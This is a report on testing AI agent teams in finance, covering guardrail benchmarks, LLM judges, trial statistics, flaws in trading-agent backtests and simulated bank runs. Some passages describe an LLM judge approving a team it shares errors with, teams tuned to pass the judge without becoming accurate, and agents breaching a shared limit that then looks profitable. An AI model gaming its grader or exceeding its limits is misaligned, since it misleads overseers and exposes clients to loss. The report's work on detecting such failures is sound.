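*SafeFinAgent* was tested with five models on FinSafe-Bench, a new set of 1,847 scenarios in trading, compliance and advice. Its checks reduced invented financial claims by 67.3% and compliance violations by 71.8%, while the team kept 94.2% of its performance on the tasks. Simpler guardrails reduced performance by 23% to 41%. The reductions in errors are relative, so the number that remain depends on the original rate. A team that broke a rule in 10% of cases would still have 282 violations in 10,000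 cases after a 71.8% reduction. The developers designed both the checks and the benchmark, and they caution that live use needs further validation. A firm can still measure its own team with and without checks at each hand-off.

### Which other benchmarks test teams

Most finance benchmarks test a single agent. The second version of the Finance Agent Benchmark, from the testing company Vals, includes 27 public questions and an agent with seven tools. *FinVault* (2026) comes closer to live work because its agents change records in a simulated system with permission checks and audit logs. *FrontierFinance* (2026) has agents build long financial models, which experts grade against detailed criteria. The agents extracted data well but did not reliably produce models a client could use and audit.

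A bank can use these benchmarks to choose a model for one role, but they do not show whether a research agent's figure will reach a risk agent intact. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) points out that in finance, errors in setting permissions, passing values to tools or referring cases to a person can matter more than how fluent the final answer is.

General benchmarks for teams fill part of this gap. Ma and colleagues provide small simulated workplaces, including one in which five service agents and a finance agent share a limit on compensation. Whether they exceeded it is checked against the payment ledger, not judged by a model. TeamBench compares teams with a single agent. Teams scored only 0.5 points higher on average over 155 tasks, which could be chance, but 15.7 points higher on the fifth of tasks that were hardest for a single agent. Neither benchmark can replace testing the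 firm's own agents on its own invoices.

### When the grader shares the team's errors

Reviewing thousands of traces by hand is expensive, so firms often use a language model as a judge. But the judge can make the same errors as the agents, just as a checking agent can, and Reid and colleagues warn that it may also agree too readily with the team it grades.

Suppose a Swedish invoice shows 48,000 "kr." and the reader records Danish kroner. A judge that also takes "kr." to mean Danish kroner will approve the record even after reading the invoice. If the firm adjusts its prompts until the judge approves everything, the team may get better at passing the judge's review without becoming more accurate.

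A judge can also report a plausible failure rate while misidentifying which payments failed. For example, if 20 of 1,000 payments are wrong, and the judge catches 12 of them but also flags 10 good payments, it reports 22 failures. That total is close to the true number, even though the judge missed eight wrong payments.

Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's decisions with people's decisions on a representative sample. If only 2% of payments are wrong, a random sample of 200 will contain about four errors, too few to estimate what share of errors the judge catches. The firm should add around 100 known errors of different kinds to the sample and count the judge's misses and false alarms separately.

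Models seem better at finding specific evidence than at assessing descriptions of it. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), models audited records of trading agents' work. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% on 12 standard tasks, and leading models could often spot changes made by risk controls. They were less reliable when the wording steered them toward accepting exaggerated claims.

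Ordinary code should check whatever it can. A program can compare the amount, account and currency of a payment with the correct ones, and plausible wording does not affect the result. *FinVerify* (2026) uses a model to organise the evidence, then fixed checks to accept the claim, reject it or leave it undecided. On answers from agents that worked in several steps, this raised the share of accepted claims that were correct from 56.4% to 76.7%, with 18.8% of claims left undecided. An error rate of nearly a quarter among accepted claims would still be far too high for payments.

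### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the invoice team completes 300 sandbox trials without a wrong payment. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the rate is *p*, the probability of 300 clean trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%

At that rate, a team that handles 4,000 payments a day would make about 40 bad ones every day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test has not shown this.

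Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation. The exact numbers rise steeply as the firm asks for more reliability. The last column is based on an assumed cost of 50 cents per trial.

| Highest failure rate allowed | Bad payments in 10,000 | Clean trials needed | Cost of the trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | About 150 euros |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2,995 | About 1,500 euros |
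| 0.01% | 1 | 29,956 | About 15,000 euros |

The model calls may be cheap compared with a single overpayment of 41,570 euros. Finding enough different invoices with known correct payments is likely to be harder than paying for the calls.

If one of the 300 trials fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. If the firm then fixes the fault, it has changed the team, so it has to restart the count. It cannot delete the failed trial and report 299 successes.

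The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble live work. If the firm tests 30 invoices ten times each, and the team always handles a given invoice the same way, the firm has only 30 independent trials and the upper limit is 9.5%. Rare kinds of invoice need their own tests. If 15 of the 300 invoices are in foreign currencies, the kind that caused the original loss, a clean result is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 18% on them.

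A sandbox can be easier than live work even if its invoices are realistic. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. If the firm observes no failures, the result is zero whatever the factor, so it is better to multiply the upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 clean trials that limit is about 1%, and a factor of three would support planning for a failure rate of up to 3%. The factor is a judgement, which the firm should revise after comparing sandbox results with live ones.

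### Why one success is not enough

A team can handle the same invoice correctly once and wrongly the next time, because model outputs and the timing of tools and messages vary. If the team fails on a certain invoice one time in five, a single trial has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Five trials have a 33% chance of missing it, and it takes 14 to bring that chance below 5%.

A firm needs to test the team on different invoices to see how widely it succeeds, and repeat each test to see how consistent it is. In FinalityBench, the program that alternates between reading and acting was right 54.0% of the time. If every trial independently had that chance of success, the program would be right all five times on only 4.6% of tasks (0.54⁵). The actual figure was 17.4%, because some tasks were easy under almost any pattern of faults and others were hard. Sharma therefore does not treat the repeated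 trials as separate evidence when calculating uncertainty.

For payments, the most useful rule is to count an invoice as a pass only if the team handles it correctly in every test run. A team that averages 98% could still get one important supplier's payment wrong nearly every time.

### Starting with small payments

Once the team has passed the sandbox tests, it can begin with payments of up to 500 euros to approved suppliers, up to a daily total of 5,000 euros. If the payment service enforces these limits, even a complete failure costs at most 5,000 euros a day. At 20 payments a day, the first 300 take 15 working days.

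Pilots usually have more human supervision than normal operation, and Reid and colleagues warn that this can hide coordination problems. A clerk who notices that a payment request lacks a currency and adds it may prevent every wrong payment during the pilot. The firm should count each such correction as a failure of the agent team. It should then reduce supervision to the planned level while keeping payment limits low, and raise the limits only if the results remain good.

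Three weeks of small payments without errors are weak evidence that the team will correctly handle a 48,000-euro invoice from a new supplier. The firm can keep human approval for large payments and continue testing them in the sandbox with realistic amounts. It should also keep the low limits through at least one month-end, when the team is busiest.

### Testing again after a change

A new model, prompt or tool can change how the whole team behaves. Reid and colleagues treat an agent with a reworded prompt or an added tool as effectively a different agent. If the firm tells the reading agent to write shorter summaries, that agent may become faster and still pass its own tests, but the summaries may leave out the supplier's country, so the matching agent starts guessing currencies.

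*Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes a tool that proposes one change at a time to a single research agent's prompt, tools or models, repeats the test questions, and accepts the change only if the result meets a fixed standard. The study kept nine of the 27 questions out of this process, and these concerned different companies from the other 18. A payments firm can do the same by reserving some suppliers' invoices for the final test. It would need many more than nine cases, because a team that passes all nine could still fail up to 28% of the time.

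After changing the matching agent, the firm should repeat the tests of that agent, the tests of hand-offs to and from it, and the sandbox and fault tests for the whole team. It does not need to retest the reader agent on its own. The tests should include old invoices, to check whether the change broke something that used to work, and new ones, to check whether the firm has merely adapted the team to its test set. If a model acts as judge, the firm should also compare its decisions with human ones again, because the changed team may make mistakes that the judge has never had to detect.

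A vendor's update counts as a change even if the firm did nothing. The firm should keep each rented model on a fixed version where the vendor allows it, and return to the low payment limits whenever a new version goes live.

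## Judging claims about trading returns

Papers and vendors use returns as evidence of how well trading agents perform because a trade, unlike a payment, has no correct answer to test against on the day it is made. Suppose a vendor tells a fund that its team of seven agents earned 24% in a six-month backtest, with a Sharpe ratio of 3 and a maximum drawdown of 5%. The fund has to estimate how much of that return it could expect to earn.

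### What the figures mean

A backtest applies a strategy to past prices and calculates what it would have earned. Maximum drawdown is the largest drop from a peak. A portfolio that rises to 1.2 million euros and falls to 1.14 million before recovering has a drawdown of 5%. Trading costs are usually given in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

The Sharpe ratio compares return with risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average daily return − daily risk-free return) / standard deviation of daily returns × √252

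The 252 is the number of trading days in a year. If a fund beats the risk-free rate by an average of 0.05% a day, and its daily returns have a standard deviation of 0.8%, its Sharpe ratio is about 1.

Short tests make the Sharpe ratio very uncertain. Its standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, so about 2 for a three-month test and 1.4 for a six-month one. The vendor's six-month ratio of 3 therefore has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 5.8.

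Judging a return also requires a baseline. In one test in *FORESIGHT-9* (2026), an agent gained 57.5% but trailed an equal-weight portfolio, which gained 66.6%.

### Five faults in backtests

Nguyen and Pham describe five common faults in tests of trading agents. Each suggests a question for the vendor:

| Fault | Question |
| --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the future | When did the model's training data end, and when did each news item become available? |
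| Missing failed companies | Who chose the shares, when, and what happened to companies that left the market? |
| Tuning to the test | How many versions did you try before this one? |
| Ignored trading costs | What is the return after commissions, spreads and price impact? |
| A single market phase | How did the team do in falling and flat markets? |

Backtests can overstate a model's trading skill when its training data covers the test period. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested agents around earnings announcements. Before correction for multiple testing, 4 of 34 variants showed a significant edge,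 and all four had been given the companies' real names. Sury, in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, describes an earlier study in which the best agents lost at least half their performance when tested on periods after the training cutoff.

News data can also leak future information into a backtest. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, but lost 6.7 basis points per trade when it could trade only at the first market opening after publication. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the market had closed. The first version of the test let the rule trade on these at that day's closing price.

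Leaving out failed companies has a smaller but still large effect. In *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026), a strategy tested on the 252 companies now in an Indian small-company index appeared to earn 26.17% a year. It earned 21.23% when tested on all 1,437 companies that had belonged to the index over the nine years studied.

Tuning a strategy to the test data is harder for readers to detect. If a developer tests 20 unrelated, worthless strategies on one year of data, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9 on average, by luck alone. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers, 75 of which contained a trading test. The median test lasted 12 months, and the median Sharpe ratio was 2.0 among the 13 papers that gave a usable one in the abstract or conclusion. Those results weren't necessarily luck, but a reader can't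 rule it out without knowing how many versions the developers tried. Only 17 of the 75 papers disclosed that number or adjusted for it.

Costs are easier to work out. A team that pays 10 basis points a day pays about 25 percentage points over a year of 250 trading days. With compounding, a portfolio that would otherwise have stayed flat loses 22%. If the vendor's team trades its whole portfolio every day at this cost, its 24% gain over six months shrinks to about 9%. If an index fund rose 12% over the same six months, the client would have done better with the fund.

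Finally, a strategy's results in a rising market are weak evidence of how it will do in a falling one. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINSABER, a framework for backtests over two decades that includes companies that were later delisted. FinAgent, a single agent with tools, had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.12 in strongly rising years and −0.38 in strongly falling ones. Buying and holding the same shares did better in both, at 0.61 and −0.28.

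### How the published systems score

Nguyen and Pham scored eight systems, six teams and two single agents, on five standards that correspond to these faults. None met more than two:

| Score | Systems |
| --- | --- |
| 2 of 5 | FinCon, HedgeAgents, QuantAgents, FinAgent |
| 1 of 5 | TradingAgents, ContestTrade, FinVision |
| 0 of 5 | FinMem |

The reported returns are striking: 405% over three years for HedgeAgents, 114% for FinCon and 52.8% for ContestTrade. All three are before trading costs.

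Even these scores look generous. Nguyen and Pham credit every system except FinMem with keeping the model from using information from after the simulated trading date. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked five of those seven papers and found no relevant disclosure about what the model might have memorized in training.

The problem extends beyond these eight. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) reviewed 164 papers from 2023 to 2025 for five biases, including using information from the future, leaving out failed companies and ignoring costs. No bias was discussed in more than 28% of the papers, and discussing a bias doesn't remove it. In Zhang's audit, 51% of the trading tests deducted no costs, and 50 of the 51 papers whose test might overlap with the model's training data did not control for this. Zhang used language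 models to label the papers and sells research tools in this area, but has published the labels and supporting quotes so that others can check them.

### TradingAgents and FinMem

TradingAgents reported Sharpe ratios of 5.60 to 8.21 on Apple, Alphabet and Amazon shares from January to March 2024. Nguyen and Pham attribute these ratios to a rising market, but Apple's shares fell that quarter. The short window is reason enough to doubt the ratios, since simply holding Tesla shares produced a Sharpe ratio of 6.00 in a two-month trial in 2025 (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *When Agents Trade*).

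The returns listed in the survey are also inconsistent. A 23% gain in three months would compound to about 129% a year, but the survey lists annual returns of 24.9% to 30.5%. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents on five shares over one year, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. The reproduction used different shares and a different period, so it doesn't disprove the original figures, but it is a better guide to what a buyer might get.

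The FinMem paper reported that its single agent with a layered memory gained 23% on Microsoft shares over six months from October 2022. When Li and colleagues re-tested FinMem over the same period for FINSABER, it lost 7.1% with the model GPT-4o-mini and gained 12.8% with GPT-4o, while holding Microsoft shares gained 21.2%. These results undermine FinMem's claim. Nguyen and Pham write that the gain became a 22% loss in FINSABER's re-test, but that figure comes from a different test. Li and colleagues took it from the paper on FinCon, a competing system, and it covers a period two months longer.

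FINSABER's longer tests are more informative. On randomly chosen shares from 2004 to 2024, buying and holding had a Sharpe ratio of 0.315, compared with 0.094 for FinAgent and −0.253 for FinMem. Li and colleagues also analysed two other sets of shares for alpha, the return that exposure to the market doesn't explain, and found no significant alpha for either agent. But FINSABER is weak evidence about teams, because FinAgent and FinMem are both single agents and Li and colleagues could not run the complete FinCon team, whose code was not public.

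### The Coordination Breakeven Spread

A vendor might argue that coordination improves each trade by enough to cover its cost. Nguyen and Pham's Coordination Breakeven Spread is meant to test this claim. It equals half the expected price improvement. If that improvement is 6 basis points, the threshold is 3 basis points, so a team of agents could trade shares in large American companies, whose spreads are 1 to 2 basis points, but not in small ones, whose spreads are 10 to 50.

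But a single agent pays the spread too, so the effect of costs depends on whether the team gets better prices or trades more often. Suppose a single agent makes 50 round trips a year, each a purchase and a later sale, and gains 12 basis points on each before costs. One team makes the same trades but gains 18 basis points on each. Another trades 150 times, and its average gain falls to 10 because the additional trades are weaker. If every trade uses the whole portfolio, the yearly results in basis points, ignoring compounding and the cost of model calls, are:

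| Cost per round trip | Single agent | Team with better prices | Team that trades more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 350 | 650 | 750 |
| 9 | 150 | 450 | 150 |
| 10 | 100 | 400 | 0 |

The team with better prices leads by 300 basis points whatever the cost. Nguyen and Pham count a round trip as two spreads, so the last row corresponds to a spread of 5. Their rule would reject this team there, even though it earns four times as much as the single agent. (Buying at the higher price and selling at the lower one actually costs one full spread, not two, so the threshold is also too strict by half.)

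The team that trades more outperforms the single agent only if a round trip costs less than 9 basis points. The breakeven rule also makes sense if the single agent would not have traded, because the team's improvement then has to cover the whole cost of the trade.

How often a system trades may matter more than whether it is a team. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) compared several systems with and without a cost of 10 basis points:

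| System | Turnover per year | Sharpe ratio without costs | Sharpe ratio with costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal-weight portfolio | 6.2 | 1.14 | 1.13 |
| FinCon (team) | 14.3 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| TradingAgents (team) | 147.2 | 1.19 | 0.89 |
| FinMem (single agent) | 192.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 |

Before costs, FinMem looks best and FinCon no better than the equal-weight portfolio. After costs, the order is reversed.

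### Trials in live or recent markets

The best way to keep a model from relying on prices it remembers is to test it on prices from after its training. *StockBench* (2025) replays such a period, while Qian and colleagues' Agent Market Arena has agents make one decision a day in live markets. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed two large groups of agents that users had set up. The DX Terminal Pro agents traded cryptocurrencies with real money, and the DXAP agents traded mostly on paper, with simulated money at live prices. Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, gave each of 200 agents a paper account.

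| Trial | Period | Costs | Baseline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StockBench | Several months from March 2025 | Included | Buy and hold | Most agents did worse |
| Agent Market Arena | August–September 2025 | None | Buy and hold | Mixed |
| DX Terminal Pro | 26 February–18 March 2026 | 2.3% per swap | Breaking even | 16.2% of 3,505 accounts made a profit |
| DXAP | June–August 2026 | 5.5 basis points per side | Human retail traders | In the final week, 15% of agents and 53% of people were ahead |
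| Wang's 2026 test | 2 January–11 November 2026 | 5 basis points plus price effects | Market and style exposure | No significant alpha |
| Fayaz and colleagues | 1–9 October 2026 | Simulated trades at live prices | S&P 500 fund | +0.62% against +1.86%; 35 of 200 agents beat the fund |

None of these results is conclusive on its own. The fee in DX Terminal Pro was deliberately harsh, at about 4.6% for buying and selling once. The human traders compared with DXAP came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders. But fees don't explain DXAP's losses, because its agents would have lost $148,000 even without them. Some models in Wang's test had training data from early 2026, which should have helped them. Fayaz and colleagues' trial lasted seven trading days, which is too short to measure skill.

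Two other live benchmarks support the same conclusion. *AI-Trader* (2025) found that most agents had poor returns and weak risk management when trading American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that models' scores on general tests poorly predicted their trading results.

Some results are better. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) reports that four separate agents earned an average of 0.050% per trade after fees over six and a half months. One earned 0.836% per trade, and another lost 0.043%. Nguyen and Pham say that QuantAgents, a team of agents, reported live Sharpe ratios of 1.76 to 2.02 from late 2024 to early 2025, but they mark it down for not reporting returns after costs.

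### Do teams trade better than single agents?

Agent Market Arena allows the most direct comparison. InvestorAgent is a single agent, TradeAgent and HedgeFundAgent are teams, and DeepFundAgent is a memory-based design adapted from a multi-agent framework. Qian and colleagues ran each with five models and also combined the models' decisions by majority vote. The table shows the returns from the majority votes, with their simple average in the last column.

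| System | Tesla | BioMarin | Bitcoin | Ether | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy and hold | 46.9% | −6.9% | 0.7% | 18.6% | 14.8% |
| InvestorAgent | 29.1% | −5.5% | −2.2% | −2.0% | 4.9% |
| TradeAgent | −0.4% | 1.2% | −7.3% | −9.9% | −4.1% |
| HedgeFundAgent | −29.2% | 23.7% | −9.1% | 39.7% | 6.3% |
| DeepFundAgent | 8.6% | 9.5% | −0.5% | 4.9% | 5.6% |

One team did slightly better than the single agent on average and the other did much worse. Agents beat buying and holding in only 5 of the 16 cases in this table, although Qian and colleagues conclude that agents consistently outperform it. Four of those five cases were on BioMarin, whose shares fell.

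Qian and colleagues also conclude that an agent's design matters more than its model, and Nguyen and Pham treat this as their strongest evidence that coordination matters most. HedgeFundAgent's results weaken Qian and colleagues' conclusion because, for each of the four assets, they are identical to two decimal places across all five models. Either the model had no influence on this system's decisions or something went wrong in the test, and in both cases the results understate how much the model matters in general.

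Having a single agent work in more steps didn't help much either. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, a multi-step agent's return per announcement was between 12.6 basis points lower and 2.9 basis points higher than the return from buying before every earnings announcement. Live trials so far give a fund no good reason to expect a team of agents to earn more than a single agent, or to expect either to beat an index fund.

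### Why profit is weak evidence of safety

A team can profit because it broke a rule. Suppose two agents share a limit of 5 million euros on one company's shares, and each buys 4 million without checking what the other holds. If the shares rise 10%, the team earns 800,000 euros instead of the 500,000 it could have earned within the limit, so the breach improves its record.

A profitable agent can also be taking a risk that has not yet materialised. Barton and colleagues found that DXAP's agents typically took positions with five times leverage, in both calm and volatile markets. The exchange liquidates, or forcibly closes, such a position when losses use up too much of the money behind it. Only 3.2% of positions were liquidated, but they accounted for 74% of gross losses. If each position independently carries a 3.2% risk of liquidation, an agent has a 52% chance of closing 20 in a row without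 one, and a vendor could present those 20 trades as a good track record.

Profit also doesn't show which part of a team earned it. When Wang took the headlines away from agents running on two of the models, they earned as much as before. A team's news analyst might likewise write a report for every trade and contribute nothing to the profit. Even a relevant calculation in the trace may not have affected the decision. DXAP's agents stated how far the price could move before liquidation in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but they chose the same position sizes whether or not they stated this distance. Positions with a stated distance were liquidated more often (5.8%) than those without one (1.2%).

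## Testing how agents of different owners act together

The tests so far examine agents that one firm controls, but in a market an agent also affects agents that the firm doesn't control. Suppose a company's treasury agent has to decide whether to keep money in a bank when other customers may be withdrawing theirs. The company tests the agent on a recorded history of withdrawals, so the agent's actions can't affect what other customers do. The agent withdraws early, recovers the company's money and passes. If a thousand companies use similar agents, their early withdrawals can make the bank fail, and no company's own tests will have shown a fault.

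### A bank run with ten depositors

Ten depositors each keep one unit in a bank. The bank has 2 units in cash and assets that will be worth 8 later but would bring in 70% of that if sold today. If everyone waits, everyone gets their money back. If one or two people withdraw early, the bank can pay them in cash. To pay a third, it has to sell assets that would be worth 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 later, which leaves 6.57 for the seven people who stayed.

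| Withdrawals | Later value of what is left | Share of each depositor who stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 6.57 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 5.14 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 3.71 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

The bank can't pay the eighth person in full, because selling everything it has left raises only 0.60.

An agent that expects three others to withdraw should withdraw too, since it gets 1 by withdrawing and at most 0.94 by staying. Each withdrawal gives the next agent more reason to withdraw. If all ten withdraw, the bank raises 7.6 units, so the rush loses 2.4 units that waiting would have preserved.

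If a firm tests its agent alongside nine simulated depositors who always stay, it will see at most one withdrawal, which the bank pays from cash. To see the failure, the firm has to let the other depositors react.

### Three situations in which agents can panic

Fu and colleagues, whose bank-run result appeared at the start of this report, built a test framework called FRAIL in which every agent's action changes the finances that the others face. It has three environments:

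- In the bank run, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw. A unit pays 1 if withdrawn and 1.114 if left to the end. The bank can sell its assets early at 0.85 per unit.
- In debt rollover, eight creditors have lent to a borrower whose assets mature in rounds 4 to 7. Two of the loans first fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the creditor then either demands repayment or extends the loan by a round. Assets sold early bring in 0.70 per unit.
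- In crowdfunding, 15 backers can each pledge one unit to a project that needs 14. Pledged money earns no interest until the project launches, so each backer has a reason to let others go first.

The simulated bank is sturdier than the one with ten depositors. It becomes insolvent only when withdrawals exceed 8.48 of the 15 units. But if it fails just past that point, a depositor who stayed gets back only about 0.84. A depositor who stays therefore gains 0.114 if the bank survives and loses about 0.16 if it fails this way. Ignoring the option to leave later, an agent should stay only if it thinks the bank has more than about a 59% chance of surviving.

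Fu and colleagues tested seven models in September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, with five trials for each combination of model, environment and rules. When the agents had no way to make commitments, the bank failed in 27 of 35 trials (77%), the borrower defaulted in 29 (83%) and the crowdfunding project failed to launch in 8 (23%). Coordination fails less easily in crowdfunding because a hesitant backer doesn't damage anyone else's position. In debt rollover, 26 of the 29 defaults came before the borrower's first assets had matured.

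No model was safe in every scenario. The bank failed in all five bank-run trials with each of the two GPT models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM. DeepSeek saved the bank in all five but defaulted in all five debt trials, so a firm that chose its model on the bank-run results alone would have picked one of the worst for lending.

### Why early commitment helped more than payment

Fu and colleagues then gave the agents three ways to commit themselves. Under paid commitments, the bank, borrower or founder offers money to agents who promise to stay, and those agents can't back out. Under unpaid agreements, it asks agents to sign, and they can leave after giving notice. In a coalition, the depositors, creditors or backers organise themselves, and members can see how much money the group has committed. The software enforces every commitment, so a depositor cannot withdraw while committed.

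| Share of trials that failed | No commitments | Paid | Unpaid agreement | Coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Unpaid agreements, coalitions and paid commitments all helped in every environment. It is much less clear whether an unpaid agreement or a coalition works better, since they differ by one trial out of 35 in bank runs and two in debt rollover. Fu and colleagues rank the coalition first in bank runs and crowdfunding by the participants' total payoff, but paid commitments launched the most crowdfunding projects.

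Payment worked less well in the two debt-like environments because promised money counts as a debt. If every depositor stays, the simulated bank ends with about 1.47 units more than it owes. Promising 0.10 units to each of the 15 depositors would cost 1.50 units and make the bank insolvent at once. Banks therefore made few offers, and depositors committed 8.9 units on average, compared with 10.2 under the unpaid agreement and 11.9 in the coalition. Across all environments, about 30% of participants had committed by the second round when commitments were paid, compared with nearly 60% when they were unpaid.

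Early commitments also give the uncommitted agents less reason to withdraw. In the ten-depositor bank, once eight depositors have locked in their deposits, the other two can both withdraw and be paid from cash, so neither needs to hurry. In FRAIL's bank runs, uncommitted agents reported a withdrawal probability of around 20% when there was a coalition, but this rose toward 53% without commitments.

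When agents committed more than 45% of funding within three rounds, 82% of trials succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. This gap overstates the effect of commitment, because the low group includes all the trials in which agents had no way to commit. Among bank-run trials that allowed commitment, the success rate still rose from 58% at the lowest levels of early commitment to 91% at the highest. But a model that commits readily may be less likely to withdraw anyway. The commitment rules also gave agents newer information, because they could learn of commitments in the same round but saw ordinary financial figures a round late. Fu and colleagues have not yet separated these effects.

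### How far the FRAIL results carry

Fu and colleagues set the finances close to the point where the outcome depends on coordination, so that failure was likely but not certain. The 77% therefore doesn't estimate how often real banks would fail. Even in easier conditions, with more cash and higher asset returns, the bank survived only 3 of 20 trials. In harsher conditions, the coalition saved it in 15 of 20. These results suggest that the danger and the benefit of commitment don't depend on one exact setting.

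In each trial, every participant was a copy of the same model, so all 15 depositors had the same tendencies. A group of different models could be steadier. If seven of the 15 depositors always stayed, the bank would survive the other eight leaving. DeepSeek depositors might be the ones who stay, but DeepSeek was only tested with copies of itself, so nobody knows whether it would stay while eight others left.

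The way agents report their decisions probably makes failures more common. Each agent states a probability of withdrawing, and the software draws the action at random. If each depositor reports only an 8% chance of withdrawing in every round, its chance of still being in the bank after 12 rounds is 0.92¹², or 37%. On average 9.5 of the 15 depositors would leave, enough to make the bank fail, although an agent that had to choose directly might stay every time. The rising probabilities show that agents became alarmed, but a few unlucky early draws may have been the cause. An obvious next test is to have agents choose directly.

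The instructions also encourage caution. They tell depositors that heavy withdrawals may signal higher risk, but not that a panic can ruin a sound bank. A firm that copies the design should vary this wording, because a result that disappears when one sentence changes is due more to the prompt than to the agent.

### When depositors can read each other's posts

Many real depositors talked on Twitter during the run on Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), but FRAIL's depositors cannot talk unless the rules give them a way to commit. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) simulates three banks, modelled on SVB, First Republic and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each. Each depositor is a GPT-4.1 mini agent that sees the bank's finances, the last round's withdrawals and posts from its neighbours in a network based on Twitter data from March 2023.

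In the one full trial that Rajan and Ruaño report in detail, SVB and First Republic failed and the regional bank survived, as in 2023. SVB's failure is a weak result because they scripted its decline. They also report that 81.3% of uninsured depositors and 34.5% of insured depositors withdrew, but SVB's total withdrawals were 30%, lower than either rate, so the figures cannot all measure the same thing.

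Their more useful result concerns how trouble spreads to First Republic. They switched the possible channels on and off, with 20 trials for each setting:

| Active channels | First Republic failed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| Posts within each bank's network | 5% |
| News of SVB's distress reaching other banks | 5% |
| Links between the two banks' depositors | 20% |
| Links and posts | 65% |
| All three | 85% |

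The separate effects add up to 30%. A supervisor who tested each channel on its own could easily conclude that First Republic was fairly safe.

Replacing the language model with a simple formula gave similar results, including the same tipping point. A bank can therefore explore this kind of contagion without calling a language model. But the similarity suggests that the study reveals little about how language models behave. The researchers' prompt included a rule that depositors are more likely to withdraw if their neighbours are worried, so the model was partly following that rule. Their comparison with economic theory doesn't add support either, because they say that one standard model predicts almost universal withdrawal from SVB, but the formula they give predicts almost none when used with their own numbers.

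Communication speeds up the run in this study but helps to stop one in FRAIL. The results are compatible because the messages differ. An agent risks nothing by posting a worry, and the worry may be wrong, whereas FRAIL's software certifies how much money is locked in. A bank that wants to calm its customers' agents is likely to do better with proof that large deposits are locked in than with a reassuring statement.

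### Herding

A run requires agents to react to each other, but agents can also sell at the same time without any contact because they are similar. Suppose 100 funds each use an agent that sells a particular stock on 10% of days. If the agents decide independently, more than 20 of them will sell together on fewer than one day in a thousand. If they all use the same model and read the same news, all 100 may sell together on one day in ten. A fund that tests only its own agent would see it sell on 10% of days in both cases.

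Economists usually study a narrower form of herding, in which traders copy each other. In a simple example, each trader gets a private hint about a share that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier traders did. If the first two buy, the third should buy even if its own hint favours selling, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so the later trades add no new information. Economists call this an information cascade. In 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3), the first two hints are both wrong and all the later traders repeat the mistake.

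Language models seem less prone to herding than people. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a study by Federal Reserve economists, repeated a classic herding experiment with models in place of financial professionals. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models followed their private hint 61% to 97% of the time, while people did so 46% to 51% of the time. Cascades affected 0% to 9% of the models' decisions, compared with roughly 20% for people. This is the best evidence that agents could make markets calmer, and Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice might lead to fewer price bubbles.

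The result depends on the instructions. When Hansen and Lee explicitly guided the models to maximise profit, they could get the models to herd in cases where copying others is profitable. A trading firm will probably give its agents that goal. Such herding is rational for each trader but can still deepen a fall in prices. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* adds that no experiment has tested whether agents herd more when markets are under stress, which is when herding would do the most damage.

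The experiment also leaves out the case of the 100 funds, because each trader in a cascade experiment gets its own hint. Agents that ignore the crowd will still trade together if they draw the same conclusion from the same news, and models often share errors even when they come from different companies.

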